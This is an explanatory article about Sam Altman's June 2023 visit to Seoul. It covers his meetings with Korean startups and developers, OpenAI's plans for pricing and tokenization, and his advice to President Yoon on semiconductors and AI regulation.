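# Sam Altman's visit to Seoul in June 2023

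## OpenAI, South Korea and how the visit was arranged

On 9 June 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the American AI company OpenAI, visited South Korea for the first time. That morning he met about 100 startup founders in Seoul at the invitation of the Ministry of Small and Medium-sized Enterprises and Startups. In the afternoon he gave a public talk to about 1,000 people and then met President Yoon Suk Yeol for about an hour.

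The day matters mainly for what followed. The ministry and OpenAI later ran a joint startup programme, which the ministry traces to that morning's meeting, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI 'K-Startup', Nurtured by OpenAI*. Altman also urged Yoon to focus on chips, and in October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with the Korean groups Samsung and SK, whose chip companies are the world's two largest memory chip makers.

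### OpenAI and its world tour

OpenAI had been famous for about half a year when Altman visited Seoul. It released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). The chatbot had ten million users within 40 days, as Yoon Seul-gi reported in *'ChatGPT' Surpasses 10 Million Users in 40 Days... Growing Interest in Korea*. GPT-4, a stronger model, followed on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported that day in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. It is a foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and adapts to many uses. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, reported that the model scored in about the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model had scored in about the bottom tenth.

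GPT-4's ability in languages other than English mattered to a company touring the world. OpenAI had translated a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 did better than its predecessor had in English. In New Delhi, two days before Seoul, Altman called the model "pretty good" in the top 20 languages and "OK" in perhaps the top 100, as Phartiyal (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*. In March, The Asia Business Daily had judged GPT-4's Korean still limited compared with large models that specialise in the language. Altman wanted Korean developers to help improve it, according to Kim, Kim and Heo (2023) in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman seeks help from Korean startups, chipmakers*.

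OpenAI had no office outside the United States at the time. OpenAI (2023) announced its first foreign office, in London, on 28 June, almost three weeks after Altman's day in Seoul.

Altman led an OpenAI team on a tour of 25 cities on six continents over four weeks in May and June. OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023) gives the tour's purpose as hearing from users, developers, policymakers and the public. Altman told an audience in Singapore that he was travelling partly to escape the Silicon Valley bubble, according to the Singapore university SMU. A Reuters story from Tokyo, carried in Inquirer's *OpenAI CEO says ‘optimistic’ on global AI coordination* (2023), described him as looking to capitalise on interest in generative AI and to influence its regulation.

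These aims are compatible, but the timing supports the reporters' reading. OpenAI was under pressure when the plans became public that spring. VentureBeat's *As critics circle, Sam Altman hits the road to hype OpenAI* noted in April that Elon Musk and several thousand others had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and that Italy had said it would ban ChatGPT over data privacy.

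Altman arrived in Seoul at the end of a week in which he had already visited Israel, Jordan, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, where he spoke in New Delhi on Wednesday 7 June. He then went to Tokyo, where he met students on 12 June, and to Singapore on 13 June. Kim and colleagues describe the Korean stop as a two-day trip, though the startup meeting, the public talk and the talk with Yoon all took place on Friday 9 June.

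### What South Korea had to offer

Koreans had taken to ChatGPT early. A Yonhap story in The Korea Times, *President Yoon, OpenAI CEO discuss ways to enhance AI cooperation* (2023), called the country one of the chatbot's most active users in the world, and Altman told the founders much the same. The story gives no figures, and Altman's remark is weak evidence because he was a guest complimenting his hosts, so it is uncertain how much more Koreans used ChatGPT than people elsewhere.

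South Korea was also one of the few countries with foundation models of its own. Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, was preparing one called HyperCLOVA X. Kim and colleagues report that Naver said the model had learned 6,500 times more Korean than ChatGPT. That figure describes the training data and doesn't measure the quality of the model's answers. Kakao, the company behind the country's dominant messaging app, also had models, and the electronics group LG had announced one, EXAONE, in December 2021. Still, in March 2023 Naver and Kakao spoke of a sense of crisis over foreign systems such as ChatGPT and asked for continuous government support, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The Shock Brought by ChatGPT... Government Launches National Response*.

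South Korea's position was much stronger in chips, but only in memory chips, which store data. The two main kinds are DRAM, the fast working memory a computer uses while it runs, and NAND flash, which keeps its contents when the power goes off. Koreans call other chips, such as the processors that do calculations, "system semiconductors".

AI accelerators are processors for training or running AI models. They are a type of system semiconductor, and many were developed from graphics chips. They perform many calculations at once but sit idle when data arrive too slowly, so manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside them. HBM is a stack of DRAM chips with a very wide connection to the processor, which lets it transfer far more data per second than ordinary memory.

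The table gives South Korea's share of the world market for each of these in 2022. The HBM figure comes from *HBM Supply Leader SK Hynix’s Market Share to Exceed 50% in 2023*, by Liu and Ju (2023), analysts at the research firm TrendForce. The other figures come from the state trade agency KOTRA.

| Kind of chip | Main use | South Korean share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | Working memory | 70.5% |
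| NAND flash | Long-term storage | 52.6% |
| HBM | Feeding data to AI accelerators | 90% |
| System semiconductors | Calculation and control | 3.1% |

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix account for nearly all of the Korean memory business. SK hynix had half the HBM market and Samsung 40%, and the American firm Micron supplied the rest. In April 2023 SK hynix was the only company mass-producing HBM3, the newest generation. All three suppliers were preparing at the time for new accelerators from the American designers Nvidia and AMD.

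The last row of the table shows South Korea's weakness in system semiconductors. By KOTRA's figures, the country had almost none of the world market, which was about two and a half times the size of the memory market. The government aimed for a 10% share by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korean System Semiconductors Weak in Chip Design and Back-end Processing*. Kim and colleagues reported that some Korean firms also planned to unveil AI chips by the end of 2023 as replacements for Nvidia's.

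OpenAI relied on processors made largely in Taiwan. Nvidia designed the leading accelerators in California but had no factories, and its main manufacturer was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Samsung also ran a foundry business, and KOTRA put South Korea's share of the foundry market at 17.3%. Altman told Yoon that OpenAI used a lot of Taiwanese semiconductors and that meeting demand would require Korean ones too, according to the reporter Kayla Lee in *President Yoon meets with Sam Altman, CEO of OpenAI*. A Korean company could already sell the memory that sits next to an accelerator, but supplying the accelerator itself was a much more distant prospect.

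### Who brought Altman to Seoul

Accounts differ on how the trip came about. Lee Young, the minister for SMEs and startups, said on the day that Altman had no plan to visit Korea when the ministry contacted him in March, and that he then readily agreed to come, as quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI, Will It Invest and Collaborate with Korean Startups?*. But the same newspaper reported in *'ChatGPT Father' Sam Altman Visits Korea... See the Korean Companion* that the Seoul event came about after Altman had announced a tour of major cities that included Seoul.

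Altman announced on Twitter on 30 March 2023 that he would travel in May and June to talk with OpenAI's users and developers, and that he hoped to meet policymakers too. In early April, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI CEO Who Created ChatGPT to Visit Seoul* reported that South Korea was among the 17 stops. VentureBeat's list of the planned cities has Seoul between Jakarta and Tokyo.

So Lee's account can be right only if the ministry made its approach before the announcement, in the first four weeks or so of March. That is quite possible, since Lee named no day. Even then, the approach may not have put Seoul on the list. A tour with stops in Tokyo, Singapore and Jakarta might well have included Seoul anyway, given how many Koreans were using ChatGPT. The ministry can more safely claim credit for shaping the visit, particularly the morning with startup founders on a tour that otherwise dealt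 mostly with regulation.

Lee Young, a former technology entrepreneur, had pushed for a meeting with Altman ever since the launch of ChatGPT, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What Will Sam Altman and President Yoon Discuss When Meeting K-Startups?*. The two sides discussed meeting in Silicon Valley or Boston during Lee's trip to the United States in April, but their schedules conflicted. The paper found it notable that Lee's relatively new ministry had secured Altman ahead of the science and industry ministries, which have a more obvious connection to AI and chips.

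The newspaper also gave part of the credit for the invitation to Lee Jun-pyo, head of the venture-capital firm SoftBank Ventures. He had known Altman since Altman's time at Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and trains new startups. The two had traded opinions on investments and stayed in touch after the founding of OpenAI. SoftBank Ventures co-hosted the afternoon talk with OpenAI, and the ministry sponsored it.

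The ministry announced its plans at the end of May and invited startups to apply between 31 May and 2 June for about 100 places at the morning session, which it named K-Startups Meet OpenAI. The Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman Holds Meeting with Domestic Startups* reported that the ministry would choose them using criteria including technical relevance. 334 companies applied. Within a day of opening, registrations for the afternoon talk had reached several times the number the organisers expected.

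### A president who had praised ChatGPT

President Yoon Suk Yeol was willing to host Altman and had already shown an interest in ChatGPT. At a briefing by the Ministry of the Interior and Safety on 27 January 2023, he said an acquaintance had used ChatGPT to write a version of his New Year's address. Yoon called the result "really excellent" and thought it could be released with a few words changed. He also told officials to look for ways to use ChatGPT in government work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Meets Sam Altman, OpenAI CEO and 'Father of ChatGPT'*.

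When he met Altman, Yoon said that he had put questions to ChatGPT himself while writing the speech, and that the answers were decent. In the January version, which is closer to the event, someone else used ChatGPT. The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon's Directive to Utilize Generative AI in Public Sector* reported that, ten months after Yoon's instruction, there was still no news of generative AI dramatically improving public services, and ministries were holding back over personal data, accuracy and cost.

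The day before the meeting, an official from the presidential office told reporters that Yoon tried to meet the leaders of global companies whenever possible, as he had with Elon Musk. The official said such people offered entrepreneurial inspiration that officials and politicians did not.

### The OpenAI party

Altman came with Greg Brockman, Brad Lightcap, Joanne Jang and several of OpenAI's technical staff. Lee Young and the Korean press emphasized this, saying that Altman had usually visited other countries alone or with only a few executives. None of these reports included a headcount, and OpenAI described the whole tour as a team effort, so the contrast may have been smaller than the hosts believed.

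Korean newspapers gave the visitors a variety of titles. Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, settles most of them:

- Brockman, a co-founder, was OpenAI's president. Reports that called him chairman were also right, because he chaired the board. Kayla Lee's "CTO" was out of date, since Mira Murati had become chief technology officer in May 2022.
- Lightcap was chief operating officer. He also managed the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, and this probably explains why some reports made him "Chief Investment Officer" or "head of investments".
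- Jang, whose name some reports spelled Zhang, led the product side of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. MIT Technology Review listed her as "Product Lead, DALL·E" in 2022, and the Korean "product manager" is close enough.

Jang is Korean-American, and Brockman's wife Anna, who travelled with him, was born in Korea, so Lee Young greeted Brockman as a "national son-in-law". Lightcap may have interested the founders more. His fund had already backed a small chipmaker, Atomic Semi, and a robotics company, Covariant, and The Asia Business Daily took his presence as a hint that OpenAI might invest in Korean startups next.

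## The startup meeting, the public talk and the developer round table

Altman had three sessions in Seoul before his 3:50 p.m. appointment with Yoon, and he talked about investment at the first, the startup meeting. That meeting and the public talk took place in the 63 Building, a skyscraper in the Yeouido district. The Asia Business Daily reported that he met startups and developers between lunch and the talk, so the developer round table probably came second.

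| Session | Time | Hosts | Audience | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Startups Meet OpenAI | 11 a.m. | Ministry of SMEs and Startups | About 100 founders, plus journalists | Conversation with Lee Young, then questions |
| Developer round table | Probably early afternoon | SoftBank Ventures | Dozens of startup heads, and developers from large firms | Questions and answers |
| Fireside chat | 2 p.m. | OpenAI and SoftBank Ventures | About 1,000 people | Moderated conversation, then questions |

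### K-Startups Meet OpenAI

The Asia Business Daily reported that about 100 startup founders attended in the morning, while Baek (2023) of The Korea Times reported 130 startup leaders and journalists. Both figures are probably right. The ministry had about 100 places for founders, and The Asia Business Daily's timetable included press questions after the founders' questions, so about 30 of Baek's 130 would have been journalists.

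"We're exploring investing more in Korean startups," Altman told the audience. Baek and Kim (2023) both report these words, Kim in a Yonhap news agency story, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he's ready to invest*. Other versions are stronger. Yonhap's headline described him as "ready to invest", and The Asia Business Daily quoted him as wanting to invest in Korean startups that build on OpenAI's platform. The blogger Haebom, who attended the afternoon talk, wrote in *Key takeaways from Sam Altman’s visit to Korea, Head of OpenAI* that OpenAI would increase its investment. The English quotation is the best guide, since two reporters recorded the same words. It doesn't commit OpenAI to investing, and neither reporter mentions a sum, a company or a date.

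In the same answer, Altman said he would be excited to explore developing AI accelerators with Korean partners. He added that OpenAI "would be delighted to host Korean startups in the United States". Hosting founders would cost OpenAI far less than investing in them, so this offer was easier to keep. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman CEO*, he also wanted to meet Korean companies often in Korea. Altman told the founders that the next three years would probably be the greatest opportunity for startups since the internet.

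Im Jung-wook, who headed the ministry's startup office, told reporters afterwards that the ministry had proposed a joint programme to OpenAI, similar to those it already ran with global companies such as Google. The Google programme, Changgu, had run for five years. It helps Korean app and game makers improve their products and sell them abroad. Im said OpenAI called the proposal a good idea, mentioned that it already gave workshops for developers, and suggested discussing what it could do for Korean startups.

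The ministry later described a firmer agreement. When it invited applications on 31 October for a joint programme, it said that Lee Young had proposed the programme at the June meeting and that Altman had accepted, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups "Recruiting Startups to Collaborate with OpenAI"*. Im's version dates from the day of the meeting and is probably more accurate, so OpenAI had likely agreed only to keep talking.

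The founders also asked about AI that creates virtual characters of dead people. Altman called this a "very complex issue" and advised businesses to proceed cautiously, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman, Creator of ChatGPT, Says "AI Is a Powerful Tool"*. He thought society first had to discuss how far to respect individual human rights. His answer left open whether OpenAI would let its customers build such products.

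### The fireside chat

Lee Jun-pyo (JP Lee) of SoftBank Ventures moderated the public talk with Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor who works on AI for language. Brockman joined Altman on stage. A recording of about an hour is online, and AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Sam Altman & Greg Brockman* reproduces its outline. Universal basic income took more than five minutes, and OpenAI's failures took three minutes. Computing hardware took about two minutes, from 50:53 to 53:01, just before a question on energy consumption. The only line about chips in Haebom's notes on the talk is that OpenAI wanted to look into working with Korea's chip industry, as the ministry had proposed.

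Altman's main worry about jobs was the speed of change. He argued that people can adapt to almost any change in the labour market over roughly two generations. "But if this all happens in 10 years, that's a new challenge," he said, according to *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation to regulate AI* (2023), a CNN report in Saudi Gazette. He expected people to have "different kinds of jobs" in future, perhaps very unlike today's. Haebom summarised this as a claim that AI will not eliminate jobs. That goes too far, since KoreaTechDesk, a Korean startup news site, reported that Altman acknowledged AI might displace workers.

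One possible remedy was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Altman presented it as only part of the answer, and Haebom's notes add education and job creation. When someone in the audience asked how students could "survive" the age of AI, Altman rejected the word and said they were about to enter a golden age, which he thought would reward people who learn new things fast. He was still worried about the "rate of change" in December 2025, when he spoke to the television host Jimmy Fallon (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*).

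Altman said that OpenAI had once concentrated on robotics, moved to language models because they proved more promising, and would change course again if a better approach appeared. He said one of the company's mistakes was its early plan to make everything open source, free for anyone to use and modify. OpenAI had come to think that this might not be safe or responsible as the technology advanced. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its models closed, because it sells access to them, though the safety concern may well be sincere.

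By February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong open-source models, and Altman's position had softened. At a closed meeting in Seoul, an executive at the Korean AI firm Wrtn asked him about such models. Altman answered that there was "definitely room for open source" but that OpenAI had not yet worked out a strategy, according to Fortune (2025).

Altman was also cautious that day about GPT-5, the planned successor to GPT-4. Kim and colleagues reported him saying that it had to meet high standards and would take a while. GPT-5 came out about 26 months later. The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025) transcribes an interview about the new model from 8 August 2025. The wait fits Altman's forecast, though it could equally reflect technical difficulty.

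### First remarks about a Seoul office

Kim and colleagues reported that Altman was considering an office in Seoul. Haebom remembered hearing at the public talk that OpenAI might open a Korean branch someday, but for now needed to learn more about the market. The accounts are compatible, since a company can consider an office long before it plans one.

In Haebom's account, Altman compares the possible Korean branch to one that OpenAI had already set up in Japan. This is clearly a mistake, because the company had no foreign office yet, though Altman may have mentioned a plan for Japan. Haebom also got the impression that Altman knew little about Korea and was mostly being complimentary, which would fit the remark about learning the market. OpenAI eventually set up in Korea, and by December 2025 its Korean head was giving a press conference there, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI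 Korea Chief*.

### The developer round table

At the round table, OpenAI met possible customers and some competitors. Kim and colleagues list the startups Upstage, Friendly AI, Scatter Lab, Hyperconnect and LunaSoft, along with developers from Naver, Kakao and the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT. There, Altman asked for help with ChatGPT's Korean.

Most of the technical remarks are known only second hand. A participant shared notes online, and others condensed and passed them on, so the wording is unreliable and it is often unclear whether Altman or Brockman was speaking. Haebom's notes support some of the content, and so does *Summary of the Sam Altman meeting held at UCL*, an account of an earlier stop in London. It includes the same plans for a cheaper GPT-4 and more customisation, and the same complaint about a shortage of graphics chips.

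According to one reported remark, OpenAI spent a whole year after GPT-3, the 2020 model that made it well known among developers, failing to build anything better and had to rebuild its entire technical system. Haebom's notes give a similar but vaguer account, in which OpenAI had failed a lot and some of its worst moments came when technical limits left a problem unsolved.

The first forecast was that OpenAI would release a model that could call functions within about two weeks. A developer's program sends requests to a model and receives answers through an application programming interface (API). With function calling, the developer also describes functions that the program can carry out, such as looking up the weather. If a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model replies with the name of the function and the details the function needs, and the program then does the lookup. OpenAI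 released function calling on 13 June, four days after the round table, and announced it in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023).

The notes also included a promise of structured answers in formats such as JSON, a standard way of writing data so that software can read it. OpenAI took longer to deliver this fully. In November 2023 it introduced a "JSON mode", which ensured that an answer was valid JSON but not that it contained the fields a developer had asked for. OpenAI added that guarantee in August 2024, with the feature announced in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). On OpenAI's test of complex formats, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had scored below 40%. Training alone brought the newest model at the time to 93%. OpenAI reached 100% by also blocking the model, at each step of writing, from choosing any text that would break the required format.

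OpenAI also expected to let customers fine-tune its models, which means training a finished model further on the customer's own examples. By November 2023 it offered fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, but only experimentally for GPT-4, where early results showed that worthwhile gains took more work.

According to the notes, OpenAI had already cut the price of GPT-3.5 tenfold and could do the same for GPT-4 in 6 to 12 months. One method was quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. OpenAI charges separately for the text a customer sends (input) and the text the model writes (output). It measures both in tokens, the small pieces into which a model divides text. The table shows its list prices for GPT-4 and the models that replaced it.

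| Model | Date of price | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| GPT-4o, updated | August 2024 | $2.50 | $10 |

Eleven months after the round table, input cost a sixth as much as it had with GPT-4, and output a quarter. The August 2024 update, two months after the forecast's deadline, cut input to a twelfth of GPT-4's price and output to a sixth. Prices therefore fell as forecast, but more slowly. When Altman returned to Seoul in February 2025, he said that OpenAI had cut costs by "about a factor of 10" in the previous year (The Korea Times, 2025). The list prices of its main model fell by much less in 2024, so he may have meant smaller models or OpenAI's own running costs.

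### Why Korean cost more than English

The price per token was only part of the problem for Korean developers, because Korean text also used more tokens than English. According to the notes, OpenAI was surprised by how many people used its models in languages other than English and planned to account for those languages in future models, including in how it divided text into tokens.

The program that divides text is called a tokenizer. *Token Analysis (AI/LLM)*, a guide to a programming language with Korean keywords, explains the usual method, byte-pair encoding:

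1. The tokenizer's designers start with text as raw bytes, the units in which computers store it.
2. They find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text.
3. They merge that pair into a single new token.
4. They repeat this many thousands of times, until the vocabulary is full.

Most of the sample is English, so common English words end up as single tokens, while many Korean words are split into several. The English word "function" is one token, for example, and its Korean equivalent, *hamsu*, is two. Customers who pay by the token therefore pay more to say the same thing in Korean. The model also takes longer with Korean text, and less of it fits into a single request.

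*Korean Penalty of Large Language Models Derived by the Tokenizer* (Moon and So, 2024) measured the difference by dividing the number of tokens in Korean translations by the number in the original English sentences. Across four tokenizers, including GPT-4's, Korean needed up to three times as many tokens as English, and some sentences needed eight times as many. Even the tokenizer for LG's EXAONE used more tokens for Korean.

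Developers had noticed how many tokens Korean text used. In *Need more efficient tokenizer for Korean*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Park complained about the cost and gave a short passage about the film *Parasite* as an example. OpenAI's tokenizer split the passage into 103 tokens, while a Korean grammar tool found 47 units. The comparison is a little unfair, because the grammar tool only has to identify words and particles, while OpenAI's tokenizer has to fit every language into one limited vocabulary. Another user replied that OpenAI already gave most Korean characters their own token and treated Korean no worse than Chinese or Japanese.

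OpenAI made the change in May 2024 with GPT-4o, which had a new tokenizer. The programmer Willison noted that the tokenizer's vocabulary had grown from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000, which left more room for other languages. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) lists token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages. The Korean version fell from 45 tokens to 27 and the English from 27 to 24, so Korean went from needing 67% more tokens than English to needing about 13% more.

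The greeting in OpenAI's announcement is a favourable example because OpenAI chose it. Mason AI Lab, a small website and not a strong source, tested a broader sample. It ran six kinds of text through the new tokenizer and found that Korean still took about twice as many tokens as English. The quality of the Korean also improved, according to OpenAI, which writes in a profile of its customer Wrtn that GPT-3's Korean read like machine-translated English, while GPT-4 and the later GPT-4.1 could handle slang and jokes.

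The new tokenizer and lower prices together reduced costs more for Korean customers than for English ones. Sending the Korean greeting to GPT-4 in June 2023 cost 0.135 cents, for 45 tokens at $30 per million. Sending it to GPT-4o in May 2024 cost 0.0135 cents, for 27 tokens at $5 per million. This matched the tenfold cut in the notes, a month before the deadline. The cost of sending the English greeting fell less than sevenfold. Text the model wrote in Korean became ten times cheaper with the August 2024 prices.

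## The meeting with President Yoon and the advice on chips and AI rules

After the public talk, Altman and Brockman went to the presidential office in Yongsan, in central Seoul, and spent about an hour with Yoon and Lee Young. Altman told the president that South Korea should concentrate on semiconductors. He also recommended that the country ease restrictions on business and take a leading role in writing international rules for AI.

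### The presidential office's account

Almost every published detail of the conversation comes from a written Korean briefing that the presidential office gave reporters, as The Asia Business Daily's *Sam Altman Meeting President Yoon* noted. Altman and Brockman presumably spoke English, so officials summarised their words in Korean and journalists translated the summary back into English. The quotations in English stories are therefore in a translator's words. The Korea Herald's story, carried by Daum as *Altman pinpoints chips as Korea's focus in talks with Yoon* (2023), attributed Altman's remarks to a "translated statement".

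The translations sometimes differ in substance. In the Herald's version, Yoon asked ChatGPT questions while writing his New Year's address, while in The Asia Business Daily's version he asked it to draft the address, which is closer to his January account of a complete draft. Some of the apparent change in his account may therefore come from translation.

The briefing is also short enough to read aloud in a few minutes, and officials chose what to include from an hour of talk. They included compliments and agreement but no disagreement or awkward questions. Altman said similar things in public that day about chips, startups and global cooperation, so the main points are probably right, but the exact wording is much less certain.

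### The conversation

This reconstruction follows the order of Kayla Lee's account, the fullest in English. The Asia Business Daily orders some of the exchanges differently, so the true sequence is uncertain.

Yoon began by talking about the worldwide craze for ChatGPT and his own experiment with it. Altman thanked him and said South Korea was one of ChatGPT's most active markets and had the technology to help it develop. He praised Korean startups as ready to compete abroad and promised that OpenAI would do its best to support them.

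Lee Young then reported to the president on her ministry's discussions with OpenAI. She listed three kinds of cooperation: mentoring and incubation (practical help for young companies), technology exchanges, and work with startups that develop system semiconductors.

Yoon asked where South Korea and other countries could use and develop ChatGPT's technology, and what conditions they would need. Brockman answered that people would use it in every field. He thought this would require hardware such as semiconductors, software that delivers services to individuals, and additions to the law.

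Since one country cannot do everything, Yoon continued, what should South Korea focus on? "The semiconductor field," Altman replied, and gave his reasons.

Yoon then said technology was moving so fast that countries had to prepare international norms against ChatGPT's side effects just as quickly. Altman agreed that norms were important for reducing risks to society and protecting individuals' interests, and said he hoped South Korea would take a leading role.

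Finally, Yoon asked for a message to Korean companies and the Korean people. Altman made three suggestions:

1. Increase production capacity for system semiconductors.
2. Remove restrictions on business activities, to build an AI ecosystem.
3. Take a leading role in shaping international norms.

### The argument for Korean chips

Altman's answer about semiconductors amounts to a short argument:

1. AI needs processors as well as memory chips.
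2. AI also handles enormous amounts of data, so demand for memory will rise sharply.
3. OpenAI relies heavily on Taiwanese chips.
4. Even if Taiwan keeps supplying them, it cannot meet the whole demand.
5. The world therefore needs Korean chips too, and many countries already want to work with South Korea.

The fourth step is about quantity. Altman's argument holds even without a conflict with China cutting off Taiwan's chips, which people often worry about.

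The case is strongest for memory. Korean companies already made most of the high-bandwidth memory used in accelerators, so they would get more orders as accelerator sales grew, whatever the president decided. The Korea Herald and Yonhap stories on the meeting both discussed memory at length, and either could easily have given readers the impression that Altman was advising South Korea to do more of what it already did best.

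His first suggestion, however, was about system semiconductors, where South Korea was weak. The advice may have been more realistic than that weakness suggests. Altman spoke of production capacity and compared South Korea with Taiwan, so he may have been thinking of Samsung's foundry business. But more factories would help only if chip designers such as Nvidia moved orders away from TSMC, and the briefing doesn't explain why they would.

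Yoon had asked Altman to choose between fields, but Altman's argument shows only that demand for chips would grow and doesn't compare chips with the alternatives. Korean companies were already pursuing one alternative, as Lee and Yang of Reuters reported that day in *OpenAI CEO encourages South Korea to supply chips in AI boom*. Kyunghoon Bae, the head of LG AI Research, told them that Korean companies first had to secure technology for "vertical AI", or AI for specific uses. Naver wanted to build localised applications for Japan, Southeast Asia and politically sensitive markets in the Middle East.

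Altman also had an interest in the advice he gave Yoon, because OpenAI was a potential buyer of Korean chips. It needed more chips than it could easily get, and another large source of processors would have increased its supply and its bargaining power, while a stronger Naver would have competed with it. This doesn't make the advice bad, since a supplier and its customer can both gain.

At least one newspaper took the advice as a request. A week after the visit, The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Opens New Horizons for Humanity... Korea Must Become a Partner* wrote that Altman had asked Yoon for more system semiconductor capacity and had offered cooperation with startups as a "carrot". That word is probably too strong, because in Kayla Lee's version the promise to startups comes before any advice on chips and has no conditions attached. But Altman was interested in Korean chips. He returned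 in January 2024 to visit Samsung's chip plant in Pyeongtaek and SK hynix's in Icheon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics-SK Hynix... Altman's Packed 19 Hours*.

### The offer to develop accelerators together

Altman had gone further with the founders that morning, saying he would be excited to explore developing AI accelerators with Korean partners. The two English reports of this sentence differ by one word. Baek has "joint chip corporations", which would mean setting up companies together, while the Yonhap story in The Korea Times has "joint chip collaborations". The Yonhap version makes much more sense, so Baek probably misheard.

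The idea seems to have come from the Korean side. According to The Asia Business Daily, the ministry pointed to the country's chip industry, talent and know-how and proposed developing AI chips jointly, and OpenAI responded well. Haebom's notes on the afternoon talk support this. Altman was therefore probably welcoming his hosts' plan in public. When Lee Young described the plan to Yoon a few hours later, she spoke only of startups, which are her ministry's responsibility.

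When asked at the morning session about working with Samsung, Hyundai Motor or LG, Altman said that South Korea was one of the few countries with many of the assets needed for real progress, and that OpenAI was "very excited to explore that". Brockman called the country "extremely well positioned" in chips and computing power and praised the government's evident wish to support the industry.

All of these are statements of interest. Only Kim and colleagues reported something firmer, that Altman said he was already in talks with Korean chipmakers about possible partnerships, but they don't quote him directly or name a chipmaker. They also say the aim was to improve ChatGPT's proficiency, which is an odd purpose for a chip deal, so they may have combined two separate remarks, one about chips and one about ChatGPT's Korean.

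During the trip, Altman met Choi Seong-hwan, a manager at SK Networks, and discussed investment in AI companies, The Asia Business Daily reported a week later. SK Networks is a sister company of SK hynix but doesn't make chips. Altman may well have been talking to chipmakers in private by June 2023, but there is little evidence of it.

### What Altman and Brockman said about rules

Altman's third suggestion, that South Korea lead on international norms, matched what Yoon already wanted. The government had repeatedly said it intended to lead on global AI norms, according to the legal research service DataGuidance. Later in June, on a visit to Paris, Yoon proposed an international body for digital norms, as he recalled that September in *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol* (Yoon, 2023).

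The second suggestion is harder to pin down, partly because the English versions disagree about its scope:

| Source | Second suggestion |
|---|---|
| Kayla Lee | "removing restrictions on business activities" |
| The Asia Business Daily | "removing regulations on corporate activities" |
| Lee and Yang | "reduce corporate regulations to foster AI projects" |
| The Korea Times | "reduce regulations on AI products and services" |

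The first three versions could cover any rule that hinders a company, such as data protection or labour law. The Korea Times version covers only rules about AI and is probably the least accurate, because the two fullest translations agree on the broader meaning.

No version of Altman's advice includes a specific rule that he wanted to remove, though Korean founders could have named some. Jang Hyung-soon, a director of the mobile-coupon company Wincube Marketing, told The Asia Business Daily that his firm had promoted a service that tracked users' movements by smartphone and offered them suitable coupons. He said it had been hard to sell because banks and card companies were sensitive about personal information. His example also shows a drawback of Altman's advice, since the people whose movements the company tracked might have welcomed the restriction.

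South Korea had no general AI law to relax, but a parliamentary committee had passed a bill on 14 February 2023 that would let companies develop AI without prior government approval, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*. The bill also provided for a national AI plan, an AI committee, ethical principles and requirements for "high-risk" AI. Lee and Yang reported that regulators could restrict a product only if they judged it harmful to people's lives, safety or rights, and that analysts in Seoul considered the bill less restrictive than the European Union's draft AI Act.

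Korean civil-society groups opposed the bill. APC, an international digital rights network, criticised its principle of "allow first, regulate later". APC argued that the bill contained no obligations or penalties to make providers control AI's risks, and no remedies for people harmed by AI. This conflicts with Digital Policy Alert's description of requirements for high-risk AI. The two may disagree about whether a requirement without a penalty counts as an obligation.

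Altman's advice on AI law therefore matched the direction parliament was already taking. The bill did not pass in that parliament, and lawmakers reintroduced it in the next, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*. The law that parliament eventually passed took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

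In public that day, Altman argued for both restraint in regulation and international control. He told the founders that people were focused on "not stifling innovation" and that any framework had to bring the technology's benefits to the world. At the afternoon talk, he said that "very, very powerful" systems needed special concern and global cooperation. According to the CNN report in Saudi Gazette, he gave little detail when asked which regulations he wanted, and said that for now it made sense for countries to form their own approaches.

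Brockman was more specific, telling the founders that AI affects every sector and so the rules should differ by sector. He wanted regulators to understand how people use a system, run small trials and consider the possible harms before applying rules. Under this approach, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a shop's chatbot would face different requirements even if both ran on GPT-4. The process could also be slow, although Yoon was asking for speed.

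### Whether the two suggestions conflict

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Altman, Brockman and their co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had proposed on 22 May that AI systems be treated differently according to how powerful they are. Under that approach, removing restrictions at home need not contradict leading on rules abroad.

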